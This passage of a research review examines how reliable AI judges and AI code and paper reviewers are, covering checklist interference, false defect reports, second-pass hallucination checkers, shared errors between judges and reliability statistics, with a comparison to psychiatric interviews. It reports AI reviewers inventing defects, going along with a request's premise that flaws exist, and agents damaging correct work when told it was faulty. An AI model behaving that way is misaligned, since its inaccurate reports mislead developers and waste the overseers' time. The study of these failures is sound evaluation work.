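Qwen3 32B, the largest judge tested, assessed medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no checks each. It gave the same answer to 88.7% of checks whether they were asked alone or in the full list, but all the answers matched for only 36% of conversations. This is about what we would expect if changes occurred independently, since the chance that nine such answers all match is 0.887⁹ ≈ 0.34. If every check must pass, a single changed answer can reverse the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent, with 73.3%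 of answers matching overall and all answers matching for only 8% of conversations. Ordinary variation between runs explains little of this, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3 32B's separate and joint scores grew with the number of criteria, from 0.20 points with two to 0.36 with eight. Scores also depended on the order of the criteria. When the researchers shuffled them, Qwen3 14B kept every score the same for only 26% of answers.

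Asgari and colleagues found much weaker interference when they moved checks to shorter or longer lists. Their Claude judges were more capable than those in the interference study, which mainly tested the difference between judging a check alone and judging it within a full list.

Separate calls did not make the answers clearly better. On the medical conversations, the untrained judges agreed with the reference, GPT-4.1, on 70% to 83% of checks when they answered separately and 73% to 82% when they answered jointly. The researchers acknowledge that related checks may sometimes supply useful context.

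Rao and Callison-Burch's larger comparison, which used human labels, supports the same conclusion. Their three judges assessed all 5,003 combinations twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

| Judge | Answers changed by an identical rerun | Additional changes from switching method | Accuracy with whole rubric, compared with separate calls | Cost of separate calls, compared with whole rubric |
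|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.5 points | +1.5 points | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.4% | 3.5 points | +1.4 points | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.1% | 10.3 points | +0.3 points | 1.23 times |

Switching method changed more answers than a rerun did, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. With the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini were each about 6 points more accurate on the learners' essays. Both were slightly less accurate on the remaining items, but those differences could be chance. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for some of the changed answers.

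The choice therefore matters more for reproducing a verdict than for getting it right, and an evaluator should record it along with the checklist. Separate calls also help while a checklist is still changing, because deleting one check can't alter the judge's answers to the others. Asgari and colleagues' method of assigning credit and blame assumes this independence.

### Asking for reasons and fixes

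*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that asking AI reviewers to justify a rejection mostly made them reject more correct programs. Five models read a written requirement and a short Python program and decided whether the program met the requirement. Under one instruction they answered only yes or no. Under a second they also explained the answer, and under a third they explained any rejection and supplied a corrected program.

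On HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. Its acceptance of faulty programs fell from 2.4% to zero. The effect on other models was smaller. Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks when it had to explain its verdict, but more when it also had to propose a fix.

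The third instruction asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the written explanation could not have caused the verdict. Asking for an explanation and a fix may have suggested that the program had something to fix.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked whether the programs labelled "correct" were correct. Many of the original labels were poorly supported. The released test code for MBPP, the largest benchmark, defined its tests but never ran them, so it had approved 252 faulty programs along with all the supposedly correct ones. The benchmark's 533 pairs of programs also covered only 91 tasks, so one mislabelled program could count against a reviewer several times.

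One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A reviewer that rejected this program would be right, but the benchmark would count the rejection as an error.

Farrag first ran the programs against stronger tests and excluded those whose labels failed. A later search for counterexamples found defects in 79 programs that had passed this audit as correct. The table shows how often reviewers rejected programs labelled correct:

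| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 1.4 |
| Newer six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 1.4 |
| Newer six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.5 |
| Newer six models, labels after the counterexample search | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.6 |

The effect on the audited programs has the same direction as in the original result. All six models rejected more correct code when they had to explain and fix it, with increases of 2.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Of the verdicts that differed between the two instructions, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection and 22 from rejection to acceptance. The relative increase is also similar to the original one.

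The problem is much smaller with these newer models. Better labels explain only part of the drop, since the newer models rejected about a third as many programs as the older ones even under the original labels. Farrag can't separate the effect of the models from other changes, such as the sampling settings. Stronger models may be affected even less. With the full instruction, the increase was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

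The lowest rates in the table may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected. An accepted program with an undiscovered defect would still count as a correct acceptance. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. If programs that fail only at extreme numerical values are considered correct, the last row becomes 5.0% and 8.7%.

Asking for explanations and fixes hardly changed how many faulty programs the reviewers caught. They accepted 1.0% of them with a verdict alone and 0.8% with the full instruction. The benefit comes after a rejection. AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted defect, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. For 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, Farrag estimates:

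| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none requested | 9.2 |

A developer who reads the reviews might accept two extra false alarms in exchange for nine working fixes. An automatic system that uses only the verdict would get the false alarms but no benefit from the fixes. The developer would also need to test each fix. Of the fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the search, 28.9% broke the program or failed to run.

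A proposed fix can also help check the rejection. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs. It withdraws the rejection if both behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs with audited "correct" labels, but raised the share of faulty programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%.

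Another possibility is to ask for the verdict alone and request an explanation and a fix only after a rejection. If the first verdict stands, this should keep the lower rate of false alarms and still give the developer both, though each rejection requires a second call. Farrag suggests this procedure but did not test it.

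## Why AI reviewers report defects that are not there

AI reviewers arrive at false findings in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Four kinds of false finding

AI reviewers sometimes hallucinate a finding, which means they report a defect based on evidence that doesn't exist. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to a Java program that only affected how the program waits for a user's record. An AI reviewer warned of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, but the change contained no query.

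AI reviewers can also misread real evidence. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review chip designs written in Verilog. Some models rejected correct designs because they misapplied Verilog's rules, such as the one that determines how many bits a value has.

A remark can also be true but outside the scope of the review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the example of a spelling mistake in a comment in a personal research notebook. It isn't a bug, and the notebook's owner may not want to hear about it.

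A reviewer may also report a matter of taste as a defect. Some of Mahmud's models rejected designs for using legal features of SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog, or for ignoring coding conventions that the specification never mentioned. If the specification had banned those features, the same objection would have been valid. A clearer scope can settle such cases, but a finding based on missing or misread evidence is wrong under any scope.

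### Safeguards mistaken for flaws

In Ulesov and colleagues' backtest study, most false accusations were misreadings. The judge typically named a flaw and cited a line that guarded against it. For example, one sound program left out training days whose outcomes overlapped with the test period and added a 21-day gap between the training and test periods. The judge reported overlapping outcomes and cited those precautions.

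A likely reason is that safeguards are described in the same words as the flaws they prevent. A careful programmer writes lines about costs, gaps and overlaps, so a search for problems with these finds those lines. Ulesov and colleagues also tried a simple rule-based checker that reacted to such phrases. It flagged all 48 sound programs and caught only a quarter of the flawed ones. If language models make this mistake to a lesser degree, work that documents its precautions could receive more false defect reports than work that does not address the problem.

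The judges' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a reported defect was real. In the 281 audits with the highest confidence (above 0.85 out of 1, and 0.94 on average), 35% of the judgements on sound programs were still false accusations. Confidence was slightly higher in the roles that made fewer false accusations. It averaged 0.95 in the two assigned roles that flagged no more than one sound program, and 0.91 to 0.93 in the two that flagged five or six. Ulesov and colleagues conclude that a confidence filter would discard the better roles' flags first, but these figures suggest it would discard the worse roles' flags first. In any case, the difference is too small to separate true flags from false ones.

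### What the error rates mean when flaws are rare

Half of the backtests in the study were flawed, and real submissions would probably contain fewer flaws. Suppose that a firm receives 1,000 programs, of which 50 are flawed. With the open instruction, the study's rates on code give:

true flags: 50 × 35/48 ≈ 36

false flags: 950 × 45/48 ≈ 891

Reviewing with the list of flaw types produces 50 true flags and 950 × 10/48 ≈ 198 false ones. The table also includes the instruction with the added statement that sound work was common, and the rates Farrag measured for reviews of short Python and Java programs.

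| Reviewer and instruction | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backtests, open instruction | 36 | 891 | 4% |
| Backtests, list of flaw types | 50 | 198 | 20% |
| Backtests, list plus "sound work is common" | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Short programs, verdict only | 50 | 35 | 58% |
| Short programs, verdict, explanation and fix | 50 | 56 | 47% |

In the study, 48 of the 58 flags raised with the list (83%) were right. The share falls to 20% here because there are 19 sound programs for every flawed one. Farrag's reviewers rejected only 3.7% or 5.9% of correct programs, but with the same mix of programs, about half of their rejections would be wrong. The zero in the third row is uncertain, since the upper end of its confidence interval (7.4%) would mean 70 false flags.

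The open instruction does not help a person decide which programs to examine. Only 4% of the flagged programs are flawed, compared with 5% of all programs, so choosing at random would work slightly better. Even if every apparent miss were a flaw that the judge had reported under another name, the 4% would rise only to 5.3%.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method for AI-assisted bug hunting, reports that the open-source project curl permanently ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

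### Why a request for problems produces them

AI assistants tend to agree with the premise of a request, and a request to find flaws implies that they exist. Farrag suggests this tendency may explain why assistants edit correct code, and cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which AI agents damaged correct work when told it was faulty.

The reply form can make the problem worse. If it requires three weaknesses, the reviewer has to supply three even for sound work, so its false-positive rate on such work is 100%. The form must therefore allow "No defect found" as an answer, and the instruction should present it as a normal result.

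AI reviewers can still report false defects when they are allowed to answer "correct" or abstain. Mahmud gave models both options, along with "buggy", and showed each model 114 correct designs and 114 faulty ones. Together, the models rejected correct designs 325 times (24%) and accepted faulty ones 59 times (4%). False-positive rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8% across models. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest rate and still caught at least 96% of the faulty designs, so a reviewer can avoid false reports without overlooking many real defects.

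Some models also seem to commit to a verdict too early. In Mahmud's standard form, the verdict came before the reason. For three models that gave short answers, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the design's logic didn't help when the verdict still came first. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections.

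AI reviewers can miss too many defects when they aren't asked to look for them, so dropping that request doesn't solve the problem. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific papers with 145 planted errors. The models found only a small fraction of the errors when simply asked for a review, and roughly twice as many when one added sentence asked them to verify the work.

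### Finding more bugs and inventing more

OpenAI ran into this trade-off when it trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers then ranked critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they preferred. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code themselves, typically for about 50 minutes per program.

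The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also an invented or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = predicted human rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer real defects but report more that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which size of bonus would be best for training other models.

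The search also forced the critic to quote a passage and comment on it, so every critique contained at least one comment. This suited the test programs, which all contained a known bug, but the critic would also have had to comment on sound code. Most of the training examples contained an inserted bug too, so the model had less practice in reviewing sound code without reporting a bug.

Programmers who edited CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and the edited critiques contained fewer invented or trivial problems than the model's own. Programmers who worked without the model invented the fewest problems.

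By late 2025 OpenAI was putting precision, the share of reported findings that are right, ahead of recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They treat a finding as worth reporting if this value is positive:

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with probability *p* of being right is worth reporting if 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must exceed 21%. The flags from the backtest list, with a 20% chance of being right, would fall just short. A spelling correction that saves one minute would not be worth reporting even if it were certain to be right, because checking it takes five.

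More information can reduce both missed defects and false alarms. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole project and let it run code, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The other comments weren't necessarily false, since authors can also ignore correct ones.

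### Quoting the line at fault

A simple remedy is to make the reviewer quote the line at fault, so that a program can check that the line exists and discard the finding if it doesn't. This removes invented quotations but leaves misreadings, remarks outside the scope and matters of taste. The backtest judge cited real lines for its false flags, and CriticGPT invented bugs even though it attached each comment to quoted code. The false warning about SQL injection also named a real part of the program. Requiring the reviewer to quote the line that creates the defect would help more. For the SQL injection warning, that line would have been a database query, and the program didn't contain one.

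Omissions are harder to support with a quote, because the missing item has no line in the text. A reviewer of the storage report could instead quote the inventory's entry for the old keys. Without an inventory, a strict quoting rule could suppress true findings. Omissions were the largest group of human comments in Yang and colleagues' study of instruction files.

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. AI judges and a person checked the explanations for all 1,309 faulty designs that Mahmud's models had correctly rejected, and 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But of all the faulty designs, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% and correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A test that counts only verdicts would also credit it for the 33% it rejected without correctly explaining the defect.

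### Checking each finding in a second pass

HalluJudge is a second AI judge that checks one review comment at a time against the code change. It rates how unsupported the comment's claims are on a scale from 0 to 4. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested it on 143 comments that an AI reviewer had written at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators had labelled 32 of them (22%) as hallucinated, using a broad definition that also covered misreadings and remarks outside the scope of the change.

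The most accurate version told the judge to argue both that the comment was supported and that it wasn't, match each claim to a line, and check the comment's scope. With Gemini 3 as the judge, its precision and recall were both 0.85. If those figures hold, it would catch 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments and wrongly remove about 5 of the 111 sound ones, cutting the share of hallucinated comments reaching developers from 22% to about 5%. A plain request for a rating did almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.82 instead of 0.85, and cost $0.009 per comment instead of about $0.014.

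These scores may look better than they are. One of the paper's eight F1 values doesn't match its precision and recall, which suggests that the scores are averages across hallucinated and sound comments. A judge that approved every comment would be right on 78% of them.

Developers' reactions are less encouraging. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 66% of the 557 comments they rated, and the share was only slightly higher, at 69%, among those that the plain version with Gemini 3 approved. That version approved 65% of the comments developers liked and, by the same figures, about 58% of those they disliked. Used as a filter, it would have removed about a third of the comments they liked. Developers can dislike a comment for many reasons, so their ratings measure usefulness more than accuracy.

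In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for reviews of scientific papers. They had a model insert false statements, such as a wrong number, into human-written reviews from two machine learning conferences. The set covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews. When general models judged whether a whole review contained a false statement, they were right 56% to 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best of them reached 82% on single sentences. A version of Qwen3 32B trained on the inserted errors reached 90% on reviews and 94% on sentences.

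Two experts also read 1,161 unaltered reviews and found false statements about the paper in 20. The detectors then had to find those 20:

| Detector | Real errors caught, out of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, out of 1,141 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
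| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |

The trained detector would leave a person with 272 reviews to read. Opus's short list was mostly right but missed three errors. Lin and colleagues suggest screening with the trained detector and leaving the decision to a person or a stronger model. They also noticed that some false alarms occurred because the detector attributed a paper's exaggerated claims to the reviewer who had quoted them.

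A second pass can also discard real defects. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) tested several filters on 848 suspected security weaknesses in add-ons for AI agents. For every 100 real weaknesses, the reported rates imply:

| Filter | Real weaknesses kept | False alarms kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 100 | 138 |
| AI judge that reads the nearby lines | 91 | 60 |
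| AI judge that reads the whole function | 64 | 32 |

The researchers considered none of these filters good enough and checked every case by hand. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar limit in industry. The best AI filter for warnings from conventional bug-finding tools was 93% to 94% accurate, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected.

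Adding more opinions doesn't reliably help. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, accuracy did not improve, because the five answers were identical for 93% to 94% of the designs. Asking a model to search again may even do harm. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review raised false positives by 62% without catching more planted errors. The figure is uncertain because Song could not fully verify the records. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that more than 80 agents, some told to refute the finding, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

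Such a test adds information that another opinion lacks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer, Skepthical, that recalculates numbers, checks equations with algebra software and reads the cited papers. They compared it with eleven other systems on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. On copies without planted errors, 2.8% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. Most of the other systems had rates below 10%.

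These rates look much better than those from the backtest study, but they are shares of flags rather than of sound papers. Real papers also contain real problems, so a reviewer looking for something to criticise can often find it. Flags about mathematics were far less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which of those flags were false, which may favour Skepthical in the comparison.

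Tools help only if the reviewer uses them. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could have downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics set but never did, even with detailed instructions. It caught 27% of the planted citation errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers. Skepthical had no advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already. Running a calculation also can't settle whether a remark is within scope or a matter of taste.

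### Sound items in every test set

Sound control items are the only way to measure how often a reviewer reports defects in sound work, though they don't prevent these false findings. They should resemble careful real work, including its safeguards, because the backtest judge misread those. A reviewer that raises no false flags on 48 sound items could still have a true false-flag rate of up to 7.4%. With no false flags on 300 items, the limit falls to about 1.3%, which would still allow 12 false flags among the 950 sound programs in the example.

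The labels need checking as well. Mahmud found that six designs labeled faulty worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulation quirks. These designs accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. All 12 models also gave the wrong answer for one other design, because its specification did not match the reference version. When every reviewer disagrees with a label, the evaluator should check it, but the OpenSSL case shows that the reviewers can still be wrong.

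## Why judges can agree and still be wrong

The agents that unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL were all wrong.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

Suppose a judge's verdict differs in 20% of pairs of runs. Whenever two runs disagree, one of them is wrong, so at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. In general:

accuracy ≤ 1 − flip rate / 2

A judge that always answers "pass" has a flip rate of zero, so its accuracy ceiling is 100%. Its actual accuracy is the share of reports that are sound, which could be 90% or 10%.

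Classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of psychological testing, has a similar rule for scores. It treats each score as a true score plus a random error. The name is misleading, because a "true score" is only the average that the same judge would give over endless repetitions, which may not be what the work deserves. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. If an evaluator measures validity as the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones, and the random errors have nothing to do with the quality of the work, then:

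validity = √reliability × correlation between true scores and correct scores

The correlation can't exceed 1, so validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. A judge with a reliability of 0.49 has a validity of at most 0.70. For a judge with a reliability of 1 the ceiling is also 1, but its validity could be anything below that, including zero. (The formula doesn't cover the judge that always answers "pass", because its scores don't vary and so have no correlation with anything.)

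### Steady scores that differ from human ratings

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small open-weight judges with people. GPT-2, a small, very old language model, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
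| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average leniency, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Random variation can't explain the low correlations. A judge's three scores for an answer typically varied by less than half a point, so the ceiling on validity was close to 1. The human scores used as the standard were also consistent, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of people, which is unusually high for open-ended answers.

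Most of the gap between Llama's scores and the human scores came from Llama's leniency, but correcting for that would leave the correlation at 0.28. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.59 on factual questions and only 0.03 on mathematics, where it repeated its scores but could not tell good answers from bad ones.

The human scores correlated at 0.16 with answer length. A program that only counted characters would therefore have had a reliability of 1 and a validity of 0.16, about half the validity of the two language models. Current judges are far more capable than these two and would probably match people better, so the study is weak evidence of how often consistent judges are this inaccurate.

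### Errors that judges share

Asking a second model may not solve this problem, because models can make the same mistakes. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, more strongly than either did with people.

Suppose that two judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 80% of the time. The value of their agreement depends on how often they are wrong about the same items:

| When one judge is wrong, the other is too | Items on which they agree | Agreed verdicts that are right |
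|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

Both judges are equally accurate in every row. As they share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the verdict is right, and in the last row the second judge adds no further evidence.

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for errors shared by ordinary AI judges and decision models that return probabilities instead of text. On all seven datasets that mostly use graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels, although the researchers had expected such different designs to make different errors. On essays by learners of English, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. Noisy labels could produce such a gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because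 individual human raters reached 0.50 against the average of the other raters on these essays.

The researchers then took the decision model Jev's 12 most confident errors in each set and counted how often three ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer. The judges did so in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been about 50%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies as the judges repeated Jev's errors in 95% of verdicts.

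Some of these may not be errors. In sets with several human raters, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about, so the judges could have reached a defensible minority view. The pattern was also weaker across all of Jev's errors. The judges repeated those errors 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six sets and 9 points more often on the learners' essays.

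Rao and Callison-Burch can't tell which of several possible causes explains the judges' shared errors. The cause could be the unwritten rating conventions that may also explain their harshness, or similar habits learned from similar training data. For example, the Decider's published training code uses a model related to one of the ordinary judges to label some examples. The paper also cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A panel of strong models from different companies may therefore be less independent than it appears.

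Combining judges therefore brought little benefit. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's. Sending a decision model's less confident verdicts to an inexpensive ordinary judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the confidence threshold was chosen in hindsight. A second judge helps only where it is right and the first is wrong, and there were few such cases with Jev. Gains with the Decider were small largely because it was already the best single judge on most sets.

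### Statistics that describe the test set instead of the judge

An evaluator without gold labels may be tempted to calculate a reliability figure from the judge's own verdicts. For yes-or-no checks, a common choice is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, from 1937:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

K is the number of checks, p is the share of answers that pass a particular check, and the sum runs over all the checks. The coefficient is high when answers that pass one check tend to pass the others.

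Suppose an error-free judge applies ten checks and half of the answers pass each one. The variances of the individual checks add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If each answer passes a random selection of checks, the total scores also have a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is 0. If half of the answers pass all ten checks and the other half pass none, the variance of the total scores is 25 and KR-20 is 10/9 × 0.9 = 1. The judge makes no mistakes in either case, so the difference in KR-20 comes entirely from the answers.

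Zhu demonstrates the problem with a real judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short answers to science questions for ten facts each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so he knew which facts each one contained. For the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge's KR-20 was 0.522, and the error-free gold labels gave 0.523. A KR-20 of 0.52 was therefore not evidence of a mediocre judge, because a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

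The near-equality is partly a coincidence. Random errors at Haiku's rate would have lowered the figure to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate held at Haiku's 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the number of facts varied between answers.

Other reliability figures have the same weakness. The error-free verdicts scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on a version of generalizability theory's dependability coefficient adapted to a pass mark. Zhu also objects to the minimum reliability of 0.70 that Choi and colleagues set for judges, because a judge's reliability falls when the texts it scores are similar in quality.

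Error rates against gold labels describe the judge, especially when the evaluator reports wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts separately. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. It credited one answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve, though the answer never mentioned a valve. The overall error rate of 4.7% doesn't show this leniency and, like accuracy, depends on the mix of test items.

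Zhu matches the questions an evaluator might ask with the measures that answer them:

| Question | Measure | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the pass-or-fail verdict right? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels |
| Where does the judge err, and in which direction? | False acceptances and false rejections for each check | Gold labels |
| Does the wording of the instruction matter? | Variance between different wordings | Several wordings |
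| Do the checks rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | Only the judge's verdicts |

Error rates for each check also help show which checks to repair. Haiku made 85 errors across 130 different checks, and five checks accounted for 25 of those errors. The experiment used one judge and artificial answers that repeated the same sentences, so Haiku's error rate on real work could be much higher. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on that rate.

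### What fixed questions can leave out

Gold labels can be used to test whether a judge answers each check correctly, but not whether the checks are the right ones. Some psychiatrists' main objection to structured interviews is similar, that the interviews may not include the right questions.

*The psychiatric interview* (Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas, 2012) argues that a fixed question assumes a symptom is already well defined and the patient only has to confirm or deny it. Many experiences take shape only when the patient describes them, and their meaning depends on their context. A patient who says "I feel depressed" may mean sadness, anger, exhaustion, a loss of meaning or even hearing voices. Two interviewers who both record "yes" agree, but neither knows which of these the patient meant.

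In one of the paper's examples, a patient said no to a fixed question about whether thoughts that weren't his own had ever been put into his head. In a conversational interview, he said that his thoughts sometimes ran out of control. When the interviewer asked whether they could feel alien, he answered that some seemed to come from elsewhere, and then that God had sent them. Interviewers who asked only the fixed question might all have recorded the same wrong answer. The conversational interviewer suggested the word "alien", which may have shaped his reply, but it was the patient who brought up God.

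An AI judge's checklist can fail in the same way. Suppose judges must check whether the storage report mentions the missing log, and the report mentions it but calls it harmless. Every judge correctly answers yes, so the report passes even though it misleads the company about the risk. A more capable judge would not help, because yes is the correct answer.

Nordgaard and colleagues recommend a conversation in which the psychiatrist must gather enough information to score every item on a list, but can choose the questions and always asks for examples in the patient's own words. They don't want to return to free-form interviews, which they call notoriously unreliable. For an AI judge, the equivalent of their recommended interview would be a checklist that also asks for the evidence behind each answer and lets the judge report when a literal answer would mislead.

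### Structured interviews compared with expert diagnoses

Nordgaard's group tested the objection in *Assessing the diagnostic validity of a structured psychiatric interview* (2012). A trained non-clinician gave a structured interview to 100 patients on their first admission to hospital. Two experienced clinicians then agreed on a diagnosis for each patient from several sources, including a videotaped conversational interview. Kappa between the two methods was only 0.18. The structured interview diagnosed schizophrenia in only 19% of the patients the clinicians thought had it, and in none of the others.

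Kvig and Nilssen (2023), in *Does method matter?*, repeated the study with 55 inpatients at a Norwegian unit for psychosis and found a kappa of 0.21. The main diagnosis differed for 33 patients. The structured interview identified 16 of the 35 patients whom the experts diagnosed with schizophrenia. Of the 19 it missed, seven received no diagnosis, and others were diagnosed with conditions such as substance abuse, depression or anxiety.

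These results show that a structured interview can miss serious illness, but they don't show that the structure caused the misses, because the two methods also differed in the interviewers' expertise and the information available to them. In Norway, one social worker without training in psychopathology did all the structured interviews, each lasting about an hour and a half. The experts were experienced psychiatrists and psychologists who could use repeated interviews, medical records, relatives' accounts and test results.

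The information available to an interviewer could by itself greatly affect the diagnosis. Kvig and Nilssen cite an earlier study in which 13.7% of patients admitted with psychosis denied all their psychotic symptoms and another 33.3% revealed only some. An interviewer who relies on the patient's word would miss many of these cases, whatever the questions. They also cite a study in which structured diagnoses became more accurate when the interviewers could also read the medical records. A fairer test would have equally experienced clinicians conduct both kinds of interview with the same records.

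*Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 comparisons of standardised and ordinary diagnoses of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The kappas averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. Ten of the comparisons used one of two short screening questionnaires for bipolar disorder, so the average is weaker evidence about full structured interviews than the title suggests. The other five used full structured interviews and had kappas from 0.33 to 0.66.

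Kappa also can't show which method is wrong when two methods disagree. Rocha Neto and colleagues follow the common practice of treating the structured interview as the standard, so they count disagreement against the ordinary diagnosis. Nordgaard's group counts it against the structured interview because they treat the expert diagnosis as the standard.

### How reliable the experts are

Defenders of structured interviews can reply that the expert diagnosis is unreliable too. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026), Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, including Nordgaard, asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Although the doctors read identical text, any two of them agreed only about 55% of the time (alpha = 0.48). More experienced doctors didn't agree significantly more.

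The doctors' disagreements followed a pattern. For one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 37% of the doctors chose schizophrenia and 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors fixed on a striking symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. Human experts can therefore share errors too.

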